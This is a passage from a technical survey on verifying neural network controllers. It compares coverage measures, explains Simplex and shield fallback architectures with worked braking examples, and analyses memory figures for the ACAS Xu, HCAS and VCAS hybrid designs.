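The last step holds with the verifier's stated confidence, here 99.99%. A sound proof would make $\rho$ zero, so the violation rate would be zero wherever the system went.

For an indoor robot, Corsi, Kim and Fox certified 78.9% of the volume with an allowance of 0.5%. The limits this gives depend heavily on how widely the robot's visits are spread:

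| Visits spread evenly over | Highest density | Limit on activation | Limit on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole space | 1 | 21% | 0.4% |
| Half of it | 2 | 42% | 0.8% |
| 10% of it | 10 | none | 3.9% |
| 1% of it | 100 | none | 39% |

If all visits fall within 1% of the volume, the average density there is 100, so the maximum is at least 100. The violation limit is then no better than $100 \times 0.005 \times 0.789$, or about 39%. The unsafe inputs may fill 0.39% of the volume, and the certificate does not rule out the robot spending 39% of its time among them. The activation limit becomes useless at a much lower concentration of visits, because once they could all fit inside the uncertified 21.1% of the volume, the robot might never leave it.

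It is normal for visits to be strongly concentrated when there are many inputs. The small network in the indoor task has 23 inputs, of which 11 are distance readings and 12 are numbers from the large model. If each input stays within 90% of its range, the visits fill at most $0.9^{23}$, or 9%, of the volume, and the activation limit is already above 100%. An input that takes only a few exact values, such as a code for which of three goals to approach, makes the density infinite.

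The limits are therefore correct but not very informative about a real robot. Corsi, Kim and Fox note that certified volume alone doesn't determine how often the shield changes an action. Their indoor robot had less certified volume than their outdoor one (78.9% versus 82.7%), yet the shield changed fewer of its actions (0.12% versus 0.74%).

A volume figure can also include inputs where no rule applies. The ten outdoor rules forbid driving outwards near the edge of the site, and each applies only to certain headings. Together they restrict the robot in a quarter of all combinations of position and heading. Any network, even an untrained one, is safe on the other 75%. If coverage were measured only where a rule applies, the 82.7% figure could be as low as 31%.

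### How an average hides the errors in ACAS Xu

Agreement with a lookup table is weaker than proof, but it raises the same weighting problem. Boniol and colleagues compared five ACAS Xu networks with the table, and the networks matched it on only 57 to 70% of the points that require a turn. The first network matched it on 57.4% of those points and 97.8% of the "clear of conflict" points.

Suppose that 95% of the table's points are "clear of conflict". The first network's average agreement is then

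$$0.95 \times 97.8\% + 0.05 \times 57.4\% = 95.8\%.$$

A network that never ordered a turn, even to avoid an intruder, would still score 95%. The average therefore barely separates it from a network that gets more than half the turns right. If each point where a turn is correct counts 20 times as much, the score of the network that never turns falls to 49%, and the other's falls to 77%.

Weighting coverage by how often each situation arises in flight probably wouldn't help, since most flying takes place with no other aircraft dangerously close. Only weighting by harm, or reporting a separate figure for the turn points, would reveal the problem. Even in the 57 to 70% figure, all disagreements count equally, so replacing a strong left with a weak left counts as much as replacing it with "clear of conflict".

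### Neuron coverage measures something else

Software testers have long used "coverage" for the share of a program's code that their tests run. *DeepXplore* (2017) carried the idea over to neural networks as neuron coverage. For a set of tests $T$ and a threshold $t$, it is

$$\frac{\left|\{\,n : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\right|}{\text{number of neurons}},$$

where $\text{out}(n, x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three different networks. A set of malware samples reached 100% on another.

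None of these percentages measures a share of the input space. A neuron counts as covered once a single input activates it, even if the network's answer was wrong, and this doesn't show how the network will behave on the next input. In an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLU nodes, a few inputs might switch on every node at least once, but a proof has to account for every combination of nodes that can be on together.

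*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether neuron coverage helps find faults. The study generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, many of them designed to increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more defects in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and the correlation was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The defects were successful adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make the network misclassify it, so the study doesn't directly address other kinds of fault.

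Other papers reach similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes came from searching for adversarial inputs and had little to do with coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures and concluded that they are poor indicators of the number of faults found.

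Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found problems with Neural Coverage, a prominent later measure in this family that tracks how widely neuron outputs vary. Adding tests could lower the score. The designers tried to fix this by ignoring any test that lowered it, but the result then depended on test order and varied by up to 10.4%. The score also has no maximum, so it can't be a percentage. Certified volume at least avoids these problems, because certifying another box never reduces it and the total is fixed.

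### Estimating operating conditions from data

An operational profile has to come from somewhere, and work from 2025 and 2026 has tried to build one from records. The simplest approach is to sort a usage log into categories and count. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which is about teams of language-model agents, adds a margin for short logs. If $m_k$ of $M$ logged situations belong to category $k$, the imprecise Dirichlet model that it uses puts the category's true share between

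$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m_k+s}{M+s},$$

where $s$ sets how cautious the estimate is. With $s = 2$ and a log of 100 situations, a category that appears three times gets a share between 2.9% and 4.9%. One that never appears gets a share of up to 2%, so an uncertified region doesn't drop out of the calculation merely because nobody has met it yet.

Choosing the categories still takes judgement. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that safety guidelines require coverage of the operating domain but leave industry standards or experts to decide how to divide it into categories. If the categories are broad enough, almost any data set will include examples from all of them.

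Data can also include every category without matching how often each one should occur. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) checked both on simulated aircraft encounters. They divided the altitude difference between the two aircraft into 100 bins, and the data reached 89.65% of the range's bins. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution extended to 2,800 feet in both directions.

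To measure the mismatch, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P$ is the target and $Q$ the data. It is large when the target expects situations that the data rarely contain. The result was 1.04, and they treat anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure. A second measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data "good". EASA sets no thresholds for either, and the target itself came from expert assumptions because no real flight data were at hand. A pass would therefore have shown only that the simulations matched those assumptions.

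In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead draw the boundary of the operating domain around recorded states. For a vertical collision-avoidance system, they had 622,110 such states and a known domain for comparison. Over 99% of the test points that their method placed inside the domain belonged there, but it recognised only 59 to 63% of the points that were truly inside, because the recorded flights never visited large parts of the domain. They also caution that dense data don't make a region safe, since dangerous conditions that occur often in the records end up inside the boundary.

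### When use changes

An operational profile describes past use, so it can go out of date. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In one, covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose the warehouse gets busier and the robot now spends 60% of its time at the dock. Coverage by volume is still 99%, but coverage by use falls from 60% to 40%, and coverage weighted by harm falls from 13% to 6%.

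The proofs remain valid after such a change, but the fallback takes over more often. That can be a problem if the fallback is a person with limited attention. Where the certificate comes from sampling, violations may also increase, since the robot may more often encounter the few unsafe inputs that the certificate allows.

Coverage by use can fall by no more than the share of visits that move from one part of the input space to another, so if at most 10% of visits move, it can fall by at most 10 percentage points. Engineers rarely know in advance how large that share could be, and Christensen, Köster and colleagues did not test their boundaries under conditions that differ from those in development. Salako and Muhammad restrict their analysis to a stable profile within a narrow slice of operation, such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second with one software version, and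 treat a different speed band as a separate slice.

Concept shift, a change in which answers are right, also affects the proofs. If the warehouse introduces a lower speed limit near people, the verifier's proofs apply only to the old rule, and engineers have to recompute the certified region before any of the four coverage figures is meaningful.

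## What theory guarantees when control switches to a fallback

The simplest guarantee covers single decisions. If the network obeys the property in the certified region and the fallback obeys it everywhere else, every action of the combined system obeys it. Corsi and colleagues rely on this argument when they leave their shield off in the certified region. The guarantee still holds after engineers merge many small uncertified boxes into a few large ones, because merging only sends more inputs to the fallback.

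Unfortunately, a system can obey its property at every step and still crash.

### A crash with no wrong decision

Suppose a delivery vehicle travels at 20 metres per second towards a parked lorry, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The property is "brake fully whenever an obstacle is less than 30 metres away". The network is certified for all gaps of 30 metres or more, where the property holds whatever the network does. Below 30 metres, an emergency brake is the fallback.

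At speed $v$ and braking strength $b$, the vehicle needs a stopping distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}.$$

The emergency brake takes over at 30 metres and brakes fully, as the property requires, but the vehicle still hits the lorry at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 30} = 10$ metres per second. The network and the fallback both satisfied the property, but the property was wrong because it used the same distance regardless of speed.

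A better verifier wouldn't have found this mistake. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that open-loop analysis alone can't justify the safety of a controlled system, because it leaves out the physics that links one decision to the next.

### Recoverable states

The remedy is to hand over while the fallback can still succeed. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, make this precise. Let $f(s, a)$ be the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. The recoverable region $R$ of a fallback $F$ is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

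$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, F(s)) \in R.$$

A set with this second property is invariant under the fallback, which means that the fallback never leaves it.

For the emergency brake, $R$ contains every state in which the gap is larger than the stopping distance, $v^2/2b$. Under full braking, each metre of travel shortens both the gap and the remaining stopping distance by one metre, so the difference between them stays the same. A vehicle that starts braking with 3 metres to spare therefore stops 3 metres short of the lorry.

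The monitor can now use a different switching rule:

$$A(s) = \begin{cases} N(s) & \text{if } f(s, N(s)) \in R \\ F(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the system starts in $R$, it stays there. The network acts only when the monitor has checked that the next state is in $R$, and the definition of $R$ ensures that the fallback also keeps the system in $R$. Since $R$ contains no unsafe state, the system never reaches one.

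Suppose the vehicle makes a decision every half second. At 60 metres it may hold its speed, because it will still have 50 metres left after half a second and needs only 40 to stop. At 48 metres, holding its speed would leave only 38, so the brake takes over and stops the vehicle with 8 metres to spare.

Engineers can also do this check before deployment by verifying that the network's action leads to a recoverable state. The certified region then consists of the recoverable states where the proof succeeds. With this property, the argument about single decisions does rule out crashes, because each correct decision leads to another recoverable state.

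The guarantee doesn't cover a system that starts outside $R$. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, exclude initial states from which no controller could avoid a crash. But $R$ also depends on the chosen fallback. A car too close to an obstacle to stop might still have room to swerve. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) therefore equips a system with several fallbacks. The network may act if at least one of them could recover afterwards, so the network keeps control in more states than any single fallback would allow.

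In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for large aircraft. They first proved regions in which an advisory is safe even if the pilot follows it forever. They then widened the regions to cover cases where an advisory would eventually become dangerous but the system can still correct it with a later one.

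### From a control envelope to a property of the network

A recoverable region belongs to one particular fallback. A control envelope is more general: for each state, it gives a set of actions from which any choice keeps the system safe. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a car at position $p$ that must stay above zero. Its controller picks a velocity $v$ at least once every $T$ seconds, and the envelope allows any velocity for which

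$$p + Tv > 0.$$

With $T = 0.5$ seconds and the car at 2 metres, any velocity above −4 metres per second is allowed. One proof covers every controller that stays inside the envelope, whether handwritten or learned.

Realistic envelopes have to allow for other road users. Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared while the rear car can be relied on to brake at only 5. The front car needs 25 metres to stop and the rear car needs 40, so the gap must be more than 15 metres. Prebet and colleagues proved an envelope of this kind in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their proof holds for any speed limit, and for reaction times and braking forces that vary within bounds.

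VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, connects such an envelope to a neural network.

1. Engineers prove that the envelope is safe. The proof supplies an invariant $I(s)$, a condition that is true at the start and stays true as long as every action comes from the envelope.
2. A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula $M(s, a)$, which tells whether the envelope allows action $a$ in state $s$.
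3. A neural network verifier tries to prove that, for every state in the range,

$$I(s) \;\rightarrow\; M(s, N(s)).$$

The third step is an ordinary open-loop problem in which the verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network picks a forbidden action. If there is no such state, the network always acts within the envelope, and the envelope's safety proof applies to the network too. The verifier does not have to simulate a journey because the theorem prover has already accounted for the physics. After retraining the network, engineers repeat only the third step.

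Standard verifiers accept only linear conditions, but stopping distances depend on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues enclose the resulting curves between straight lines, run a standard verifier, and then check each apparent counterexample against the exact curve. The largest network they verified had 270 ReLU nodes, slightly fewer than a single ACAS Xu network has.

Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control example shows how a failed proof can set a boundary that also accounts for physics. Their first network chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. They retrained it twice, starting more of the training runs in regions where the verifier had found counterexamples. The verifier then certified the network everywhere except where the distance was below 0.08 (on a scale of 0 to 100) and the relative speed was between −2 and 0.1 (on a scale of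 −200 to 200). They propose an emergency brake as the fallback in this region, which is about 0.0004% of the range by area.

That proof took 124 seconds and has no time limit. Teuber and colleagues also tried four tools that instead follow the system's possible movements forward in time. Only one of them proved anything: it took 711 seconds to show that the system is safe for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009% of the states. (VerSAILLE also works on collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, where it has produced both proofs and counterexamples.)

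In another example, a network steered an airship around obstacles in gusty wind for 30,000 steps without a crash, yet the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Random testing had missed the dangerous sequences of gusts because they were very rare.

### Four architectures compared

Designs that combine a network with a fallback differ in what engineers prove beforehand and what the system checks while it runs.

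| Architecture | Proof before deployment | Check at run time | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The fallback stays in its recoverable region | At every step: does the network's action keep the state recoverable? | The fallback takes over, traditionally for good |
| Shield on every step | The rules always leave an allowed action | At every step: does the action obey the rules? | The shield replaces that action |
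| Shield only in uncertified regions | As above, and the network obeys the rules in the certified region | At every step: which region is this? In uncertified regions: does the action obey the rules? | The shield replaces that action |
| Synthesized backup program | The program stays inside an invariant set | At every step: does the network's action keep the state in the set? | The program chooses that action |

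Only the selective shield requires a proof about the network. The other three guarantee safety while treating the network as a black box, so it can be any size. Verifying the network lets the system skip the full check on most steps, which matters when the check is slow, and even more when the fallback is a person, who can't approve ten actions a second.

In the Simplex architecture, the monitor can simulate one step ahead or compute every state the system could reach in that step. Phan and colleagues add retraining. While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing actions that are not carried out, and a training algorithm penalises the unrecoverable ones. They tested the penalties on a pendulum that a controller has to balance upright. Networks trained on the fallback's corrected actions proposed an unrecoverable action in every one of 1,000 test runs, while networks penalised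 for their own unrecoverable proposals made none. If a fallback corrects mistakes during training without penalising them, the network may never learn to avoid them.

Many learned systems have no backup controller to begin with. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, generate one by searching for a simple program that imitates the network and is easier to verify. For a balancing pendulum, the program was a single line,

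$$a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega,$$

where $\eta$ is the angle and $\omega$ the angular velocity. A solver then looks for a set of states that includes every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and is closed under the program, so that each step from inside the set ends inside it. If the solver finds none, the search uses the counterexample to look for a better program.

The proved region that Zhu and colleagues found for the pendulum was much smaller than the range their safety rule allowed. Even so, the network never left that region in simulation, so the backup never had to act. A small proved region need not interfere with a network that already stays inside it.

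### A shield must always have a move left

A shield works only if it can find an allowed action, but rules that are each sensible can together forbid every action. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) gave a robot's shield two kinds of rule in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Collision rules limit how far the robot may turn or drive when its distance sensors detect something close. A loop rule forbids repeating a recent action in the same place. In a dead end, the robot can obey the collision rules by standing still, but the loop rule doesn't allow it to keep standing still.

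A set of rules is realizable if the shield can satisfy it in every situation. In symbols, with $o$ for what the robot observes, $h$ for the shield's memory and $\varphi$ for the rules,

$$\forall o, h \;\; \exists a : \; \varphi(a, o, h).$$

Realizability is a much stronger requirement than satisfiability, which requires only that the rules can be met in some situation. Kim and colleagues check realizability before deployment and use the term "proper shield" for a shield that passes the check.

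Testing is a poor substitute for the realizability check. Kim and colleagues ran 500 episodes with each of several versions of the loop rule. When the rule covered the last 100 steps and sorted actions into coarse categories, the shield ran out of allowed actions in 336 episodes. It never ran out with finer categories, but the realizability check showed that this version also has situations with no allowed action. Five hundred episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6% per episode.

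The check can also be too strict. Kim and colleagues note that it may reject a shield because of states that a shielded robot would never reach. One fix is to require an allowed action only in states the shielded system can reach. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a shield non-blocking if it allows an action at the start and every action it allows leads only to states where it allows another. The paper proves that every non-blocking shield is realizable, even if an adversary decides how the environment responds.

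A recoverable region provides such a shield. In every state in $R$, the fallback's action is allowed and keeps the system in $R$, so the system always has at least one allowed action. In the braking example, a rule against colliding in the next step would fail the realizability check, because no action satisfies it at 20 metres per second and one metre from the lorry. Engineers would learn from the failed check that the rule has to take effect earlier.

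### How wide the margin must be

So far the fallback has taken over instantly and the monitor has known the exact state. In practice, sensors are imprecise and switching takes time, so the monitor has to act before the system reaches the boundary. Let $e$ be the largest sensor error and $r$ the fastest rate at which the measured quantity can change. The total delay is

$$\tau = t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{switching}} + t_{\text{handover}}.$$

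The true value can differ from the measured one by $e$ and then move by $r\tau$ before the fallback acts, so the margin must be at least

$$m = e + r\tau.$$

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the second term as a common technique, with one time step as the delay. For a region made of boxes, engineers would extend each uncertified box on both sides along every input, using that input's error and rate. This puts the fallback in charge before the system enters the box. It doesn't ensure that the fallback can recover from there, so the boxes must also cover every state from which it can't recover.

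In the braking example, the vehicle's speed may change during the delay. If it accelerates at $a$, it covers $v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2$ metres and ends up faster. The higher speed lengthens the stopping distance by

$$\frac{(v + a\tau)^2 - v^2}{2b} = \frac{a}{b}\left(v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2\right).$$

Adding the two distances and the sensor error gives

$$m = e + \left(1 + \frac{a}{b}\right)\left(v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2\right).$$

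Prebet and colleagues use the same correction, without the sensor error, for the time until the controller's next decision.

Suppose the sensor error is 1 metre, and detection and switching take 0.1 seconds each. An automatic brake reacts in another 0.1 seconds, for a total delay of 0.3. A person needs 10 seconds, for a total of 10.2. The margin comes on top of the 40 metres needed for braking:

| During the delay, the vehicle | Margin, automatic brake | Margin, person |
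|---|---|---|
| slows by 1 m/s² | 5.8 m | 123 m |
| holds its speed | 7 m | 205 m |
| accelerates by 2 m/s² | 9.5 m | 432 m |

At constant speed, the automatic brake must receive control at 47 metres and the person at 245. If the sensors have a range of 300 metres, the same network with the same proofs can act alone over 84% of that distance when the brake is its fallback, but only 18% when the person is.

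If the sensors have a range of only 200 metres, a person can't serve as the fallback at this speed. The vehicle would have to slow to about 16.8 metres per second before the handover could work. In the table, gentle braking during the delay cuts the person's margin by 40%, but it requires an automatic system that can be trusted to brake. The 10-second takeover time is only an example, and real times have to come from trials with people.

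In the ACAS X proofs, Jeannin and colleagues also account for the pilot's reaction time. They first prove which regions are safe if the pilot reacts immediately, then extend the proofs to a pilot who needs time to react. They assume that the pilot responds within 5 seconds to most advisories and within 3 seconds to one that strengthens an earlier advisory, and then accelerates at a specified minimum rate. At a closing speed of 1,000 knots, the highest they consider typical, two aircraft get about 1.4 nautical miles closer in 5 seconds.

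### Switching back and forth

Once the fallback has moved the system away from danger, the monitor has to decide when to return control to the network. If it returns control as soon as the state is back across the boundary, the network may make the same move again, and control can alternate every few steps. If the fallback is a person, they would have to take over or hand back control at each switch.

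The original Simplex design avoids this by leaving the fallback in control permanently, which usually means giving up on the task. Phan and colleagues suggest two other rules. The monitor can simulate the network for a number of steps and return control only if no new switch would occur in that time, or it can wait until the state is some distance inside the switching boundary. In the braking example, the brake might take over at 47 metres and the network might get control back only once the gap exceeds 67 metres.

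Phan and colleagues say that the choice of rule for returning control doesn't affect safety. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) warns, however, that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable on its own, so it requires a minimum time under the fallback before control returns. These claims can both be right because they concern different properties. The invariance argument ensures that the state stays within $R$ under any pattern of switching, but the vehicle could still swing from one edge of a wide recoverable region to the other without settling on its path. The argument assumes that the margin covers the delay of every switch.

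A shield that replaces single actions can cause a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that with collision rules alone, robots stopped crashing but often moved back and forth until time ran out. One robot's network received no distance readings, although its shield did. That robot reached its goal in 40% of runs with the collision rules, 47% with a rule against looping added, and 69% when the shield also chose the allowed action closest to the network's proposal.

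### What every guarantee assumes

All of these results depend on the dynamics model that supplies $f$. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 2.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 80 metres to stop. The automatic brake would still take over at a measured distance of 47 metres and start braking with as little as 40 metres left, and the vehicle would hit the lorry at 14 metres per second.

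The model can be wrong even in simulation. In the written specification for Prebet and colleagues' highway study, the "brake" action slowed the car, but in the simulator's default setup it lowered a target speed by one notch. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. The safety proof applied to the specification, so it gave no assurance about networks trained in that setup. One type of shield guards against such mismatches by intervening only while the observed motion fits the model. In this study, the simulator differed from the model so often that this check would have disabled the shield in most states, so Prebet and colleagues had to relax the check.

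If the dynamics are partly random, there may be no region from which recovery is certain. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, calculate an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state instead. They divide the input space into cells and use a verifier to find the set $A_c$ of actions that the network might choose somewhere in cell $c$. The limit for each cell is

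$$p(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid c, a)\, p(c'),$$

where $T$ is the probability of moving to cell $c'$, chosen pessimistically, and $p$ is 1 for any cell that overlaps an unsafe region. If the verifier can't rule out either of two actions, with risks of 2% and 6%, the cell counts as 6%. An inconclusive proof then raises the estimated risk, and engineers can decide how much risk should trigger the fallback.

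The guarantees also depend on the monitor detecting everything relevant to safety. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers observe the full state, and note that reconstructing it from partial observations is error-prone. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the robot without distance readings still collided in about 1% of runs with the full shield, even though the rules were realizable. The shield's distance sensors pointed in directions about 15 degrees apart, so at 2 metres an object up to half a metre wide could go undetected between two of them. Kim and colleagues say that more sensors would prevent these collisions.

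Finally, the property has to cover everything that could go wrong. Prebet and colleagues prove two results for a pair of cars in one lane. The controlled car's fallback is to brake if it is behind the other car and to accelerate if it is in front. Both proofs are correct, but neither applies to a car with one vehicle close ahead and another close behind, which would need to brake and accelerate at once.

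## Exhaustive computation: aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is the most complete test of the scheme. Its specification is a finite table, so a computer can check every part of a chosen range and store a fallback wherever the network fails. No programme of test flights could cover the whole range. But the computation can't show that the range includes the encounters a drone will meet, or that the table gives good advice.

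### Checking 304,000 boxes

Mathieu Damour and nine colleagues carried out such a check in 2021 for *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. The table has entries only at grid points, so the team used neighbouring grid points as the corners of boxes. For each box $l$, every advisory that the network could give there had to be among the table's:

$$\text{decisions}_{NN}(l) \subseteq \text{decisions}_{LUT}(l).$$

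The team first ran DeepPoly, a fast verifier that over-approximates, so each box was marked either "proved" or "unknown". This pass took about 15 minutes. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then checked the unknown boxes for another 48 to 63 hours, depending on which of three sets of networks was involved. The team added the boxes that still failed to the safety net, along with their table entries.

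DeepPoly did well where one advisory in the table scores much better than the others, but struggled where the top scores are close, which is mostly where ACAS Xu orders a turn. When the aircraft are more than 10,000 feet apart, about 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict". Within 5,000 feet, only 15% are, and 74% are strong turns. The solvers therefore spent most of their time on situations where a wrong advisory would do the most harm.

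The 304,000 boxes cover only encounters at the same altitude in which the drone flies at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. The table lists 12 values for each speed, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of speed intervals. Covering them all would take 36.8 million boxes and, at the same rate, eight to ten months of solver time. Faster verifiers have since made this less of an obstacle. Damour's team argued that the chosen speeds are the worst case most of the time, because slower aircraft get similar advisories. That is an assumption about the table, and the proofs don't cover other speeds.

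### Boxes with several acceptable answers

In 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, so a network that passes must give that advisory everywhere in the box. The other 13% cross a border between advisories, and in those boxes the property allows more than one advisory.

Suppose the table gives "clear of conflict" at one grid point, "strong left" at the next, and "clear of conflict" again at the third. Each of the two boxes between these points contains both advisories, so a network that advises "clear of conflict" throughout passes in both, even though the table gives "strong left" at the middle point. The check can therefore miss any feature of the table that is only one grid point wide. It does catch wider features, because if the table gives "strong left" at two neighbouring points, the box between them contains only that advisory, and the network must advise it at both points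 to pass.

Some freedom is reasonable between grid points, because the table has no entry there and either neighbour's advisory is defensible. But *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* also describes the hybrid's outputs as exactly the same as the table's, which the property doesn't guarantee. Engineers could get that guarantee at the grid points by also running the network on each one.

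### Conflicting memory figures

The design is meant to save memory, but published accounts disagree about how much the networks use. The 2021 paper gives 150 megabytes, and Christensen and colleagues give 122 to 218. Two members of the 2021 team report far less elsewhere. Pagetti gives 3 megabytes, and Claviere (2020), in *Safety of NN Controlled Systems*, gives 2.4. A count of the parameters supports the lower figures. Each of the 45 original networks has 13,305 weights and constants, which at 4 bytes each take up 53 kilobytes per network and 2.4 megabytes in total.

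The figures for the safety net are harder to reconcile. The 2021 paper gives 974 kilobytes for the networks that Katz and colleagues had verified, and about 4 kilobytes for each of two sets of networks that the team trained. Christensen and colleagues give 162 and 39 kilobytes for the same two sets. A failed box takes up 24 bytes, so 4 kilobytes would mean about 170 failed boxes, while 974 kilobytes would mean about 41,000, or 13% of all boxes. One of the new sets has the same layout as the old networks, so retraining alone would have to account for the difference between them.

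All these safety nets are small partly because they cover only one pair of speeds. Boniol and colleagues, drawing on Clavière's later doctoral thesis, give a combined size of about 65 megabytes for the networks and safety net when the design fixes only one of the table's inputs.

### Running the network on every grid point

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published a new version of the design along with its code. They applied it to two open-source simplifications of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. HCAS gives the same five horizontal advisories as ACAS Xu, with both aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 feet per second. VCAS gives nine vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

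In this version, Christensen and colleagues ran the networks on every grid point instead of using a verifier, and stored a correction wherever the networks' answer differed from the table's. This leaves no grid point undecided, and no correct point ends up in the safety net just because it shares a box with a wrong one.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
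| Share of grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB, or mebibyte, is 1,048,576 bytes.)

To choose the networks, Christensen and colleagues tried 120 combinations of depth, width, activation function and training target, and trained each one five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes worked best. Training a network only to pick the right advisory, rather than reproduce every advisory's score, typically cut the number of corrections by a factor of ten or more. The 2021 team found the opposite, but tried this kind of training on only one design, which was much wider. Both teams trained and tested on the whole table, which would be a mistake in most machine learning but is acceptable here because the network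 only has to memorise known answers.

The VCAS result is surprisingly poor. In the trial runs, the typical VCAS network had an error rate one to two orders of magnitude lower than the typical HCAS network, but in the final system the VCAS error rate is six times higher than the HCAS rate. A single bad network could explain this, because eight perfect networks and one that errs on a fifth of its grid points would average 97.8% accuracy. If so, most of the corrections would be for one previous advisory, and retraining its network would remove most of them.

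The guarantee of agreement with the table holds only at the grid points. In operation, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point before it consults either the safety net or the network, much as Jia and Rinard proposed. The original tables instead interpolate between the scores at neighbouring points, so the system and the tables can give different advice between grid points. HCAS's grid is coarse, with a direction every 9 degrees, so rounding can change the direction to the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, this shifts the intruder's assumed position sideways by almost 1,600 feet, over three times the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. The 2021 proofs do cover the space between grid points, but with the looser standard described above.

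### A plain table would be smaller

Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB (4,096 MiB) that a table for ACAS X needs. On that basis, the design shrinks HCAS by almost three orders of magnitude and VCAS by somewhat more than one. But HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than ACAS X, so their own tables are much smaller too. A table that stores only the best advisory, at one byte per grid point, needs

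$$40 \times 53{,}792 = 2{,}151{,}680 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.1 \text{ MiB}$$

for HCAS and

$$9 \times 4{,}053{,}465 = 36{,}481{,}185 \text{ bytes} \approx 34.8 \text{ MiB}$$

for VCAS. The HCAS safety net and its networks are more than twice as large as this plain table, and the VCAS version is more than six times as large. For HCAS, the networks alone already take up more memory than the table. Since five advisories fit into 3 bits and nine into 4, the tables could shrink further, to about 0.8 and 17.4 MiB.

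The VCAS figure is high because each stored correction takes about 280 bytes, most of it overhead from the search structure. A plain table stores its answers in grid order, so it needs neither coordinates nor a search. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a leaner format would reduce the VCAS system to 20 MiB. A grid point's number fits into 22 bits and its advisory into 4, so the roughly 814,000 corrections would fit into 2.5 MiB, and the whole system into about 4 MiB. The idea could therefore compress VCAS well below 17.4 MiB, although the published version doesn't. HCAS would need much smaller networks as well as a leaner format.

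The same objection applies to the 2021 design. With altitude and speeds fixed, the ACAS Xu table has 41 × 39 × 39 grid points for each of five previous advisories, or 312 kilobytes at one byte per point. The five networks that cover this case take 266 kilobytes before any corrections, although they also accept other speeds. For the 65-megabyte version, fixing any one input would leave a plain table of at most 45 megabytes covering all previous advisories.

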